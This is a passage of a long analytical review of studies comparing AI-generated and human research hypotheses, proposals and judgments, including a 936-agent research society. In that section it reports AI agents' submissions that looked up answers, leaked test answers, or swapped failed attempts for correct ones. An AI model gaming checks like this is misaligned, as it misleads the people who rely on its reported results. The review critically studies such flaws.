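Bao and colleagues compared the content of the AI and human hypotheses without relying on ratings. The clearest difference was in null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. In one example, the puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months relates to their feelings about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the feeds makes no difference, because hostility between parties comes from stable identities. GPT-4o proposed that showing people more opposing content would reduce their hostility.

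The count included only nulls that the authors or models predicted would be true, not the formal "no difference" statements that many researchers write down only so that a statistical test can reject them. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the authors proposed at least one null in 103, while each of the 18 models tested did so in between 1 and 33. The rates were similar when the models received each paper's whole introduction, with sentences close to the authors' hypothesis removed, and for 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint and were very unlikely to be in any model's training data. For papers in which the authors had proposed a null, at least one model also proposed one only 9.4% of the time.

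This is good evidence that these models rarely propose nulls, but it has little bearing on which source has better hypotheses overall. People rarely propose nulls either, so a model that never did would differ from the authors in this respect on only about 1% of papers. The omission could still matter on those papers, because a well-chosen null can stop a field from spending years on an effect that does not exist.

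The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. The authors wrote their papers after seeing their results, and some may have adopted a null hypothesis only when they failed to find an effect. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors could draw on experience and preliminary results that the models lacked. The models were also told to propose "publishable" hypotheses, and journals publish few null results, so a model could reasonably have avoided proposing any nulls.

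The source of the tendency is unclear. If it came from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, raw models should propose more nulls than their assistant versions. Two did, but a third proposed slightly fewer.

Bao and colleagues also searched the abstracts of almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts without a null statement had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers taking hypotheses from AI could have caused the rise, but one cannot tell from an abstract where a hypothesis came from. AI may also have drawn researchers towards large datasets, in which non-significant results are rarer.

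### Variety

Bao and colleagues measured how varied the hypotheses were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracting the numbers for its puzzle, and calculating how widely the results spread. Older chat models, and newer ones running without reasoning, tended to give similar answers to the same puzzle, even when different companies had built them. Reasoning models' answers varied more (0.15 against 0.09 on one measure) and did not differ significantly in spread from those of human authors.

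The finding about reasoning models is encouraging but limited. Bao and colleagues report no equivalence test for it, though they ran such tests on several of their other findings of no difference, so they could have missed a moderate gap between reasoning models and people. Each model also answered each puzzle only once, so the spread shows how much a model's answers vary across thousands of different puzzles. It does not show whether a model would keep finding new answers to the same puzzle. The agent in the Stanford trial did not, and a reasoning model might not either.

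### Which hypotheses scientists would pursue

Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true than ones they thought were novel. When the same scientist rated two hypotheses equally in other respects, one extra point for probability went with 0.31 extra points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Biologists and medical researchers gave more weight to probability than social scientists did.

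Willingness also rose with similarity to the scientist's own hypotheses. On a scale where identical texts score 1, a 0.1 increase in similarity went with a rise of about 0.13 points in willingness, roughly the same as one extra point for novelty. This may be partly because scientists already have the equipment and skills to test ideas close to their past work. Even so, it suggests that an AI could produce highly original hypotheses and scientists might take up few of them.

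Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones who gave the same ratings. The gap between the most and least cited scientists in a field averaged 0.16 points on the 7-point scale. Seniority had no detectable effect on the ratings for novelty, feasibility or probability, so the reluctance does not seem to come from a lower opinion of the hypotheses. Previous work involving AI made no difference to willingness.

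The average combines fields with very different results. The drop from least to most cited was 0.51 points in social science but only 0.06 to 0.12 in the other three fields. Judging by the published margins of error, none of those three smaller drops is clearly different from zero on its own. The evidence that senior scientists are reluctant is therefore much stronger in social science. This evidence also concerns stated intentions, and a senior scientist may have less room for a new project.

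Social scientists rated AI hypotheses lower for novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in other fields did. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because social science has several competing theories for most questions, so a hypothesis that is sensible under one theory may look wrong to a scientist who prefers another. They think this is more likely than a shortage of social science in the training data, since phrases from the social-science puzzles were more common in a large sample of training text than phrases from biology or chemistry.

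That explanation is plausible, but social scientists may also be stricter raters. Bao and colleagues say they have not established that a given score means the same thing in every field. Ratings of human hypotheses would also have helped here, because if social scientists had rated those lower than biologists did too, the gap would be weak evidence about AI.

### Two smaller comparisons with human proposals

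*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* includes the human baseline that the Chicago survey lacks, though on a much smaller scale. Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight projects, such as a search for galaxies whose central black holes are brightening or fading. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher working on the topic wrote a one-page plan. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one too, in a single attempt between June and September 2025. The 32 plans each had a method of no more than five steps in under 300 words. ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans so that mistakes would not reveal their source.

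Four senior researchers who co-wrote the paper scored the plans blind from 1 to 5 on structure, methods, resources and feasibility. The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. DeepSeek's averaged 3.74, Claude's 3.52 and ChatGPT's 3.25.

There were only eight human plans, so the human average is uncertain by about half a point in either direction, and the near-tie is weak evidence that the two groups were equally good. The human plan scored higher than the average AI plan in five of the eight projects, but one unusually thin human plan scored 2.4 and lowered the human average by 0.16. Reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, so the review was only partly blind in practice.

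Laboratories may care more about whether AI helps people write better proposals than about whether it can replace them. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 student teams, some of which worked with AI and some without. Each team wrote a one-page proposal on an assigned question in language processing or machine learning, such as how to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. The teams revised their proposals a week later, making 70 proposals in all, 36 of them from teams with AI.

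On a scale from 1 to 5, human reviewers scored proposals from teams with AI 0.04 points higher for overall quality than those from teams without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.40, so the true effect could be a moderate gain or a moderate loss. A week of revision raised scores by 0.18 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.30. This effect was easier to detect because each team's second version could be compared with its first.

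The comparison between teams was much less controlled. Teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one of the 20 cases, so differences between questions could have hidden an effect of AI or produced a false one. Chen and colleagues also do not say whether the reviewers knew which teams had used AI. The result is a reason to doubt that AI made a very large difference to these students' proposals, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects or about experienced researchers.

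### AI judges and AI proposals

If AI models could judge hypotheses reliably, they could screen far more than human experts have time to read. Bao and colleagues tested three models as judges: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The models scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale and rarely used the extremes, even when instructed to use them for clearly poor or excellent work.

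AI judges in all three studies also scored AI work higher than human work. The table shows their scores alongside human reviewers' scores, where the studies include both. For the student proposals, "AI" means teams of people working with AI.

| Material and scale | AI judge | Judge's score for AI | Judge's score for human | Reviewers' score for AI | Reviewers' score for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
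| Hypotheses from preprints, novelty (1–9) | DeepSeek R1 | 7.30 | 6.20 | – | – |
| Hypotheses from preprints, novelty (1–9) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.67 | 4.36 | – | – |
| Physics plans, average score (1–5) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Physics plans, average score (1–5) | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Student proposals, average score (1–5) | GPT-4.1 | 3.90 | 3.76 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

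The physics plans provide the clearest evidence of a bias, because the AI judges and human reviewers scored the same plans with the same instructions. Both AI judges scored the AI plans almost a full point higher, while the human reviewers had no preference on average. Claude and ChatGPT both gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans, so the judges were not simply favouring their own company's model. The AI plans' advantage was largest for clarity and structure and smallest for whether the methods suited the goal, which suggests that the judges were responding partly to AI models' neat, uniform writing.

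The gap in novelty scores in the Chicago study could reflect the design of the test as well as a bias towards AI. The judges rated novelty relative to the context and puzzle, which o3-mini had written from each paper's introduction. An introduction usually leads up to the paper's hypothesis, so that hypothesis may seem less surprising than one from another source. The judges scored the human hypotheses 2–4% higher on feasibility and probability, but the difference was not statistically significant.

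A judge can also match experts' scores closely without being good at choosing between ideas. GPT-4.1's scores for the student proposals differed from the reviewers' average by 0.48 points, whereas individual reviewers differed from it by 0.57. But when several proposals addressed the same question, GPT-4.1 agreed with the reviewers as a group about the best one for only 55% of the questions, while individual reviewers did so for 70%. The comparison probably favours the reviewers, because their own scores seem to count towards the group's. Scores close to the average are little help to a laboratory choosing one idea to test if they put the wrong idea first.

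### A model trained on experts' ratings

Bao and colleagues got better results by training a judge on the survey itself. They showed Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, and it learned to give the scientist's preferred hypothesis a higher score. Because both ratings in a pair came from the same person, it didn't matter whether that person was generally strict or generous.

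The researchers then tested the model on ratings that were not in its training data. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. In social science, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%. Guessing would give 50%, and three leading models from other developers, trained to predict human preferences, scored between 47% and 55%. The best ordinary AI judge reached 59–61% when it compared two hypotheses directly instead of scoring each one separately. However, the judges' answers in such comparisons often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

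As a human benchmark, Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, where one reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's 61% of the time. The trained model's figures are slightly higher, but they don't show that it is better than a human expert, because the conference reviewers judged papers, mostly in computer science, rather than short hypotheses in biology or social science. No second expert rated the hypotheses in the survey, so there is no direct measure of how often two experts would agree about them.

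If scores are normally distributed, accuracies of 62–69% correspond to correlations of about 0.37 to 0.56. The true correlations are probably somewhat lower, because the test left out pairs that the scientist had rated equally, which are the hardest to separate. The range includes 0.44, the correlation at which the AI overtook the humans in the invented best-of-N example. But that was a correlation with the ideas' true quality, and this model predicts only how scientists rate them.

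Some of the model's accuracy could also come from recognising how closely a new hypothesis resembles the scientist's own. Its instructions included the scientist's hypotheses, and scientists tended to rate similar ones as more probable and feasible but less novel. Recognising this resemblance would be of little use for ranking ideas on a question that nobody has studied yet.

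## A society of 936 AI agents compared with human research

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Ahmad, Schmidgall, Buehler and colleagues posted on 19 November 2026, describes AI agents that proposed hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. In the Chicago survey, by contrast, nobody tested the hypotheses that the models wrote. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' papers with human research in two ways. Most of the figures below on the agents come from the detailed summary in Maier (2026), *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

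### Twelve weeks of research by agents

The company alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing scientific papers, led the project. It grew from one laboratory to five and finally to 35. People in each laboratory provided the hardware, set the budget and chose the research topics. The agents did the rest, and people were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers. About two-thirds of the 936 agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Over twelve weeks, the agents posted 936 studies to a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew science magazine *Hayadan*, reports that the subjects ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies.

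People chose the topics, so the project shows what agents do once they have a field, but not whether they would pick fields worth working on.

Most of the experiments involved training or examining language models that anyone can download, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models of that size take little computing power to run, so other agents could check a result by rerunning the code. Each study came with its raw data, and a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. When agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

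A result can be reproducible and still not support a paper's claim. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor. The editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious flaw in each. One program looked up the answers, one prompt listed the functions that a model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own submission, found that test answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

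Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This hit rate is hard to interpret. It can't be compared fairly with published human research because journals publish few null results, whereas the agents eventually earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, the agents also wrongly treated a non-significant difference as proof that no effect existed, so some of the hypotheses they rejected may be true.

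### Ratings against human preprints

In the first comparison, Ahmad and colleagues removed the authors' details from 202 agent papers and a matched set of human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models then scored each paper out of 10.

| Measure | Agents' average score minus human average |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (whether claims fit the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
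| Reproducibility detail | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The Gemini models read only the text of the papers, and other results from the same project give good reasons to distrust text-only judges. In one test, all 21 such judges failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. Without the code, a judge also can't check whether an experiment did what the paper describes, which is a large part of rigour.

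The claim calibration score is particularly hard to accept as it stands, because the agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Human preprints may overclaim even more, or the Gemini models may have given higher scores to cautious wording.

The human lead in novelty is only 0.39 points, but it is more credible than its size suggests. AI judges in the Chicago survey scored AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. If the Gemini models share that tendency, the true lead is larger.

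The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, though not significantly. Maier attributes the leading laboratory's advantage to its structured pipeline for replicating results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as more rigorous than human research, but the evidence supports this only for agents working under that laboratory's procedures, as rated by two AI judges. If the pipeline led agents to re-test known results, it could also have lowered their novelty scores.

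### New concepts in continual learning

The second comparison concerns continual learning, the agents' largest line of research. Continual learning means training a model on new tasks without it losing what it learned from earlier ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves, and proposed no solution.

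These gaps are much larger than the one in novelty scores, but the human baseline is also much stronger. Conference reviewers look for new methods that beat existing ones, so they had already selected the human papers for the qualities that the comparison measures, while the agent studies went through no such selection. If the conferences accepted one submission in four and no rejected paper introduced anything new, 22.5% of all human submissions would contain something new, close to the agents' 20%, and 19% would beat the strongest existing method, against the agents' 11%. This is an extreme case, because many rejected papers do propose something new, but it shows how much of the gap selection could explain. Comparing the agents' work with all submissions, or with unselected preprints on the same subject, would remove this selection effect.

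The agents had different incentives too. A researcher who finds that a method fails usually has to fix it before a leading conference will accept the paper, whereas the agents could post the diagnosis without a fix. Their reliance on small models may also have limited them, since some problems worth solving appear only in larger systems.

Even so, the agents probably introduced fewer new ideas than people did. Where agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. The agents also did not build much on one another's work, as their citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

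### The kinds of ideas that models propose

Agents might introduce few new concepts because they run cautious experiments or because their ideas are limited from the start. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* examines only the ideas. Its human baseline is 11,683 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, and each proposed a new idea with a motivation and a method.

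Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted every idea into one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method. The researchers checked its labels on 150 papers, and agreement was high (0.84 for motivation and 0.81 for method, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories, so agreement may be somewhat lower on other papers.

The clearest difference was that the models' ideas were more often motivated by a need to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence. This was the motivation for 12.1% of human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. In a closer analysis of two models, "integrate" described the central step in 34% of their ideas and 2% of human ones. People more often proposed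 replacing one component of a method, with 9% of human ideas doing so and under 1% of the models'.

Reasoning before answering made the imbalance worse. It raised the share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the Chicago survey, reasoning models gave more varied answers. The two findings can both be true because the measures differ. A model could propose a connection every time but vary widely in the things it connects.

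The task may have encouraged this pattern. Each model received a few papers and was told to find gaps across them, which invites ideas that combine the papers. The human authors did not start from those sets of papers, which a model chose by working backwards from the humans' finished work. The model that extracted the human ideas was also told to state how each one differed from earlier work, which may have made them look less like combinations. The researchers report that other prompts gave the same result and that summaries of the full papers did not help, but neither check changes the basic task. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though a fourfold difference is probably too large for the task to explain entirely.

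### Matching the choices that researchers made

Two other studies test whether AI systems arrive at the same ideas as particular researchers. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) used 152 papers that the ICLR conference chose for talks in 2026. (This is a different Si from the one who led the Stanford trial.) Their main agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used this older model because its training data ended before the papers appeared.

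The agent had three separate tasks. First, it received a paper's references and a broad topic, such as "Agent Safety", and proposed research ideas. Second, given the paper's actual idea, it planned experiments. Third, given the actual findings, it wrote a paper. Each task started from the human version, so a mistake in one did not affect the next. An AI judge then scored the agent's work against a checklist of elements from the original, giving 1 for each element present, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a missing one.

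On this scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.65 for writing the paper, 0.36 for planning the experiments and 0.29 for the idea, counting only its closest idea for each paper. The average over all its ideas was 0.15. Its closest ideas fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the research problem but only 12% of those about the method. A more specific topic raised the scores. According to another AI judge, 78.4% of the agent's ideas recombined elements of the references it had received. In a sample of 20 that the researchers read, 17 of the agent's ideas did so, compared with none of the human ones.

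A score of 0.29 is difficult to interpret without knowing how a second group of researchers would have scored if given the same references and the topic "Agent Safety". They would probably have written a different paper too, but Si, Chu and colleagues have no such comparison.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues mainly tested how well the AI proposals, in four areas of AI research, had anticipated the papers that people published in 2026. The blind ratings described earlier were a secondary test. For each 2026 paper, an AI judge checked whether any of the most similar proposals shared its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan. Rarer kinds of agreement counted for more.

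The 2026 papers covered only 11% to 14% of one another's ideas by this measure. The proposals averaged roughly 2% coverage, about 18% of that human level. They did slightly better on the literature they cited, at 26% of the human level. The proposals shared problems and motivations with human papers much more often than they shared approaches, and the same was true among the human papers.

Each AI set held 300 proposals, while each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, which could have put the AI side at a disadvantage. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two models write as many proposals as there were papers. Coverage rose slowly and then levelled off far below the human level, so more proposals of the same kind would evidently not have closed the gap.

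### Whether similarity is a good yardstick

These three studies measure how closely AI ideas resemble human ones. An idea can differ from human research without being worse, and one that is better than anything in the literature might match no published paper.

The reasons for using similarity are mainly practical. Si, Chu and colleagues point out that it takes extensive testing to establish whether an AI idea is new or valuable, while published human research is already available for comparison. Published papers also show which work researchers chose to do and finished, which ratings don't. If an AI's ideas never resembled this work, researchers would need other evidence that the ideas were good.

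Similarity to human ideas is a useful substitute for quality only if more similar ideas tend to be better. Much of the evidence in *IdeaTaste* suggests the opposite. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout anticipated the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating from human reviewers, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest rating, 46.9, and was among the models that anticipated the fewest human ideas. Six models are too few to establish a general rule.

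Zhong and colleagues also compared proposals that had a counterpart among the 2026 papers with proposals that had none. Reviewers read 48 of each, along with the same numbers of matched and unmatched human papers.

| Average score (0–100) | AI proposals, matched | AI proposals, unmatched | Papers, matched | Papers, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 39.2 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Feasibility | 66.2 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
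| Expected success | 54.2 | 46.6 | 69.0 | 72.4 |

They conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than opportunities that researchers overlooked, but the table supports this only weakly. Matched and unmatched proposals had almost the same overall ratings. The unmatched ones scored 7.6 points lower on expected success, but with 48 proposals in each group and two reviews of each, that difference could easily be due to chance. Expected success is also a guess about work that nobody has done, and such guesses barely predicted the outcome in the Stanford trial. Among human papers, the unmatched ones scored slightly higher on both feasibility and expected success, so lacking a counterpart is not a bad sign in general.

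Zhong and colleagues are more cautious in an appendix, where they say that low matching does not in itself imply low quality. They describe their measure as agreement with the choices a research community went on to make. On that narrower reading, the result is solid evidence that these models are poor at anticipating what AI researchers will do next.

A model can also tend toward a different kind of idea than people do without being vague. In *Measuring the Gap*, at least 47% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas connected existing strands. But GPT-5.4-mini rated Sonnet's ideas less generic than the human ones and slightly better at identifying a precise mechanism or obstacle (2.60 against 2.56 out of 3). Most of the other models scored worse than people on both measures.

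For a laboratory that already employs good researchers, similarity to human research could be a drawback. A system whose proposals all appeared in the following year's journals would score perfectly on these tests, but it would only save the laboratory time by providing those ideas earlier. The most valuable ideas would be good ones that the laboratory's own staff were unlikely to have.

The findings about narrowness matter more to such a laboratory than those about difference, because a large pool of ideas loses much of its value if many of them take the same kind of approach. This would be true even if each idea were as good as a typical human one. Using several models may not solve the problem, because *Measuring the Gap* found that ideas from two different companies' models resembled each other more than either model's ideas resembled the human idea.

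Carrying out a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals would show whether the unmatched ones are worse, but there appears to be no published trial of this kind. Mathematical results are a partial substitute because they are easier to check. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, a community of AI agents that choose their own lines of research without a central coordinator. Working on 12 construction problems and two further case studies, the agents obtained results new to the literature on five problems. These included new arrangements of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11-dimensional space, and a substantially better lower bound for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

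No earlier paper contained these results, so a comparison with the existing literature would have counted them as misses. They show that a community of agents can produce results that are both new and better. But people had already posed the problems and defined what counted as an improvement, while the agents studying continual learning had to decide for themselves what was worth improving.

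## Predicting which ideas will work before they are tested

Agents that set their own direction have to judge ideas before testing them, because they can propose far more than they can test. Producing ideas and choosing among them are separate skills. A system could write a hundred proposals, five of them excellent, and be unable to tell which five. Selection accuracy in the best-of-N formula refers to this ability to choose.

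In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, in sets of five that they ranked from most to least worth pursuing. Another agent then attempted all of them, and AI judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. The proposing model's first choice was also the judges' favourite in 38% of the sets, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the model had written first did about as well, so there is little evidence that the rankings helped. AI models made all of these judgments, so the result needs checking against human ones.

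To test how well a judge can pick ideas that will work, researchers show the judge two ideas, or the set-up of an experiment, without the results and count how often the judge's prediction is correct. In BrainBench (2024), an early example, the judge had to tell the summary of a neuroscience paper from a copy with altered results. Language models did better than human experts. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider that task easy, since even a small model with some extra training gets more than 80% right. A judge might also spot the altered copy because its results fit badly with the rest of the text, and that skill would not help with an experiment that nobody has run.

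### Pairs of ideas from published papers

Wen and colleagues, who include the lead author of the Stanford trial, set a harder task. The judge reads descriptions of two methods with the same purpose, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which scored higher on a set of benchmarks.

A language model extracted methods and results from papers at leading AI conferences. Each pair consisted of two methods whose results appeared in the same paper, so differences between laboratories could not affect the comparison. The winner was the method that did better on most benchmarks. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so the model wrote each rival's description from the paper that had introduced it. Students then checked the test pairs against the original papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell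 from 11% to 2.5%.

This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The system's central model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was trained on data up to 1 June 2024. Every test pair included at least one method published after that date, so the model's training data could not have contained the answer.

The system's search agent looks for earlier papers on similar methods or their components, reads them in full and summarises what is relevant. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the 6,000 older pairs then picks a winner. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. By this rule, the system was right on 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with the search agent's help. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering removed the gain.

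For a human baseline, 25 researchers in language processing made predictions for 45 of the pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending nine minutes on average. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than guessing, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic raises the human score to 27 pairs (60.0%), but this figure is inflated because the team chose those researchers by their scores on the same pairs.

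A lead of seven pairs in 45 could be luck. If the two scores came from separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. A test that compared their answers pair by pair might give stronger or weaker evidence. The scoring rule put the system at a disadvantage, since people answered each pair only once and could not lose points for changing their answers.

The system might also have used a shortcut. Papers usually report that a new method beat older ones, so the system could do well by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other features the system might favour, such as specialised or mathematically complex methods. When such a feature did not point to the winner, average accuracy was 68.5%. The system therefore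 seems to use some of these features without depending on them.

A more serious limitation is that most failed ideas never appear in a paper, and those are the ones a laboratory most needs to screen out. The researchers therefore tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas from the Stanford trial, about half of them generated by AI. The system predicted whether each idea had beaten the existing method that the participants compared it with. Leaving out ties, it was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%).

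This test is the most relevant to a laboratory, but it provides the weakest evidence. With 33 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the system may have been guessing. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many ideas beat the existing method. If 21 of them lost, a judge who always predicted that the new idea would lose would have matched the system's score.

If the system's accuracy holds up, it would be high enough to matter. Under the normal model, 64% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 with the true outcome, and 77% to about 0.75. Reviewers' ratings in the Stanford trial were much more weakly correlated with outcomes.

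### Small models trained on leaderboards

A small model can be trained to make this kind of judgment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) draws 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked methods by their scores on public benchmarks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 20% of the test pairs right before training and 77.1% afterwards. GPT-5, without such training, got 61.1%. The scoring rule was again strict, so guessing separately each time would score 25%.

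The small model's lead over GPT-5 depends on the test set. Mule and colleagues divided the ideas from each period between training and testing, instead of testing only on later ones. Training could therefore have taught the model which kinds of method did well in particular years, and that knowledge is less useful for judging a new idea. On 705 pairs from 2024 or later, all outside language processing, most of the trained versions of Qwen3 scored between 41% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. These pairs differed from the training data in date and subject, so either difference could explain why the lead disappeared.

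The best trained version scored 67.5% on the test pairs that Wen and colleagues built, a good result for a small model trained on different data. But Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its pretraining data may include some of the papers behind those pairs.

That version also had to explain its choices. As training went on, its explanations shrank to superficial remarks, such as that an idea was better because it was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. A researcher could use such a model to sort a long list of ideas, but its explanations would be little help in deciding when to overrule it.

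### Agreement with experienced researchers

In some fields, no benchmark can settle which idea is better. One example is AI safety research, which aims to reduce risks from AI systems. Much of that work concerns future systems, so nobody can yet measure whether it succeeds. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which studied proposals in this field, therefore uses the preferences of experienced researchers as its answer key.

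Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the first on 77% of these pairs.

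Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, more than any other model in the test. Most other models were close to chance. When Fable 5 reasoned briefly before answering, it agreed with them on 48%.

Part of the gap seems to come from pairs in which both proposals responded to the same research question. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on that. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the models' scores on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions. If that figure and its overall score come from the same runs, it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs, far below chance.

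The 77% measures how often experts agree in cases chosen to be clear, not how often they are right. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so a model that disagrees with experts is not necessarily a worse judge of which would work. TASTE is better evidence on whether a model could stand in for a colleague who comments on drafts, and Fable 5 was clearly not good enough for that.

Journals' decisions are another, much larger record of human preferences. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked models to read a short description of a management study's question and theory and predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. After training on 4,479 other papers, a model with only 4 billion parameters was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote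 of journal editors and editorial board members and an average of 31.1% for eleven leading models without such training.

The editors had to judge without the methods and results they normally see, and each description received only about three of their ratings. Even so, the result suggests that journals' past choices contain a pattern a small model can learn. But that pattern reflects what editors accept, which may include fashions and shared mistakes, and a paper in a leading journal can still be wrong.

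### Laboratory results and future discoveries

Experiments in the natural sciences produce measured outcomes, but models have had difficulty predicting them. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. One question is which of several chemicals that protect marine worm larvae during freezing will leave the most larvae alive after a three-minute exposure. In the experiment, all the chemicals gave the same survival rate when used alone. Other questions require a number or a written prediction.

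Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, most with doctorates, answered about 20% of the questions in their own subfields correctly. These scores are much lower than those for pairs of AI methods, but guesses were also much less likely to be right because many of the questions had no list of options.

The experts and models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave. A high rating from an expert could therefore justify skipping an experiment, but one from a model could not.

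Experts can't have made many such predictions. If they were right 80% of the time in the top group and at least 5% of the time elsewhere, their overall accuracy of 20% means that the top group contained at most a fifth of their answers. Laboratories would also often learn little from an experiment with a predictable result. The experts' ability to tell which of their predictions are reliable would save some wasted effort, but would not help much in choosing among the uncertain experiments.

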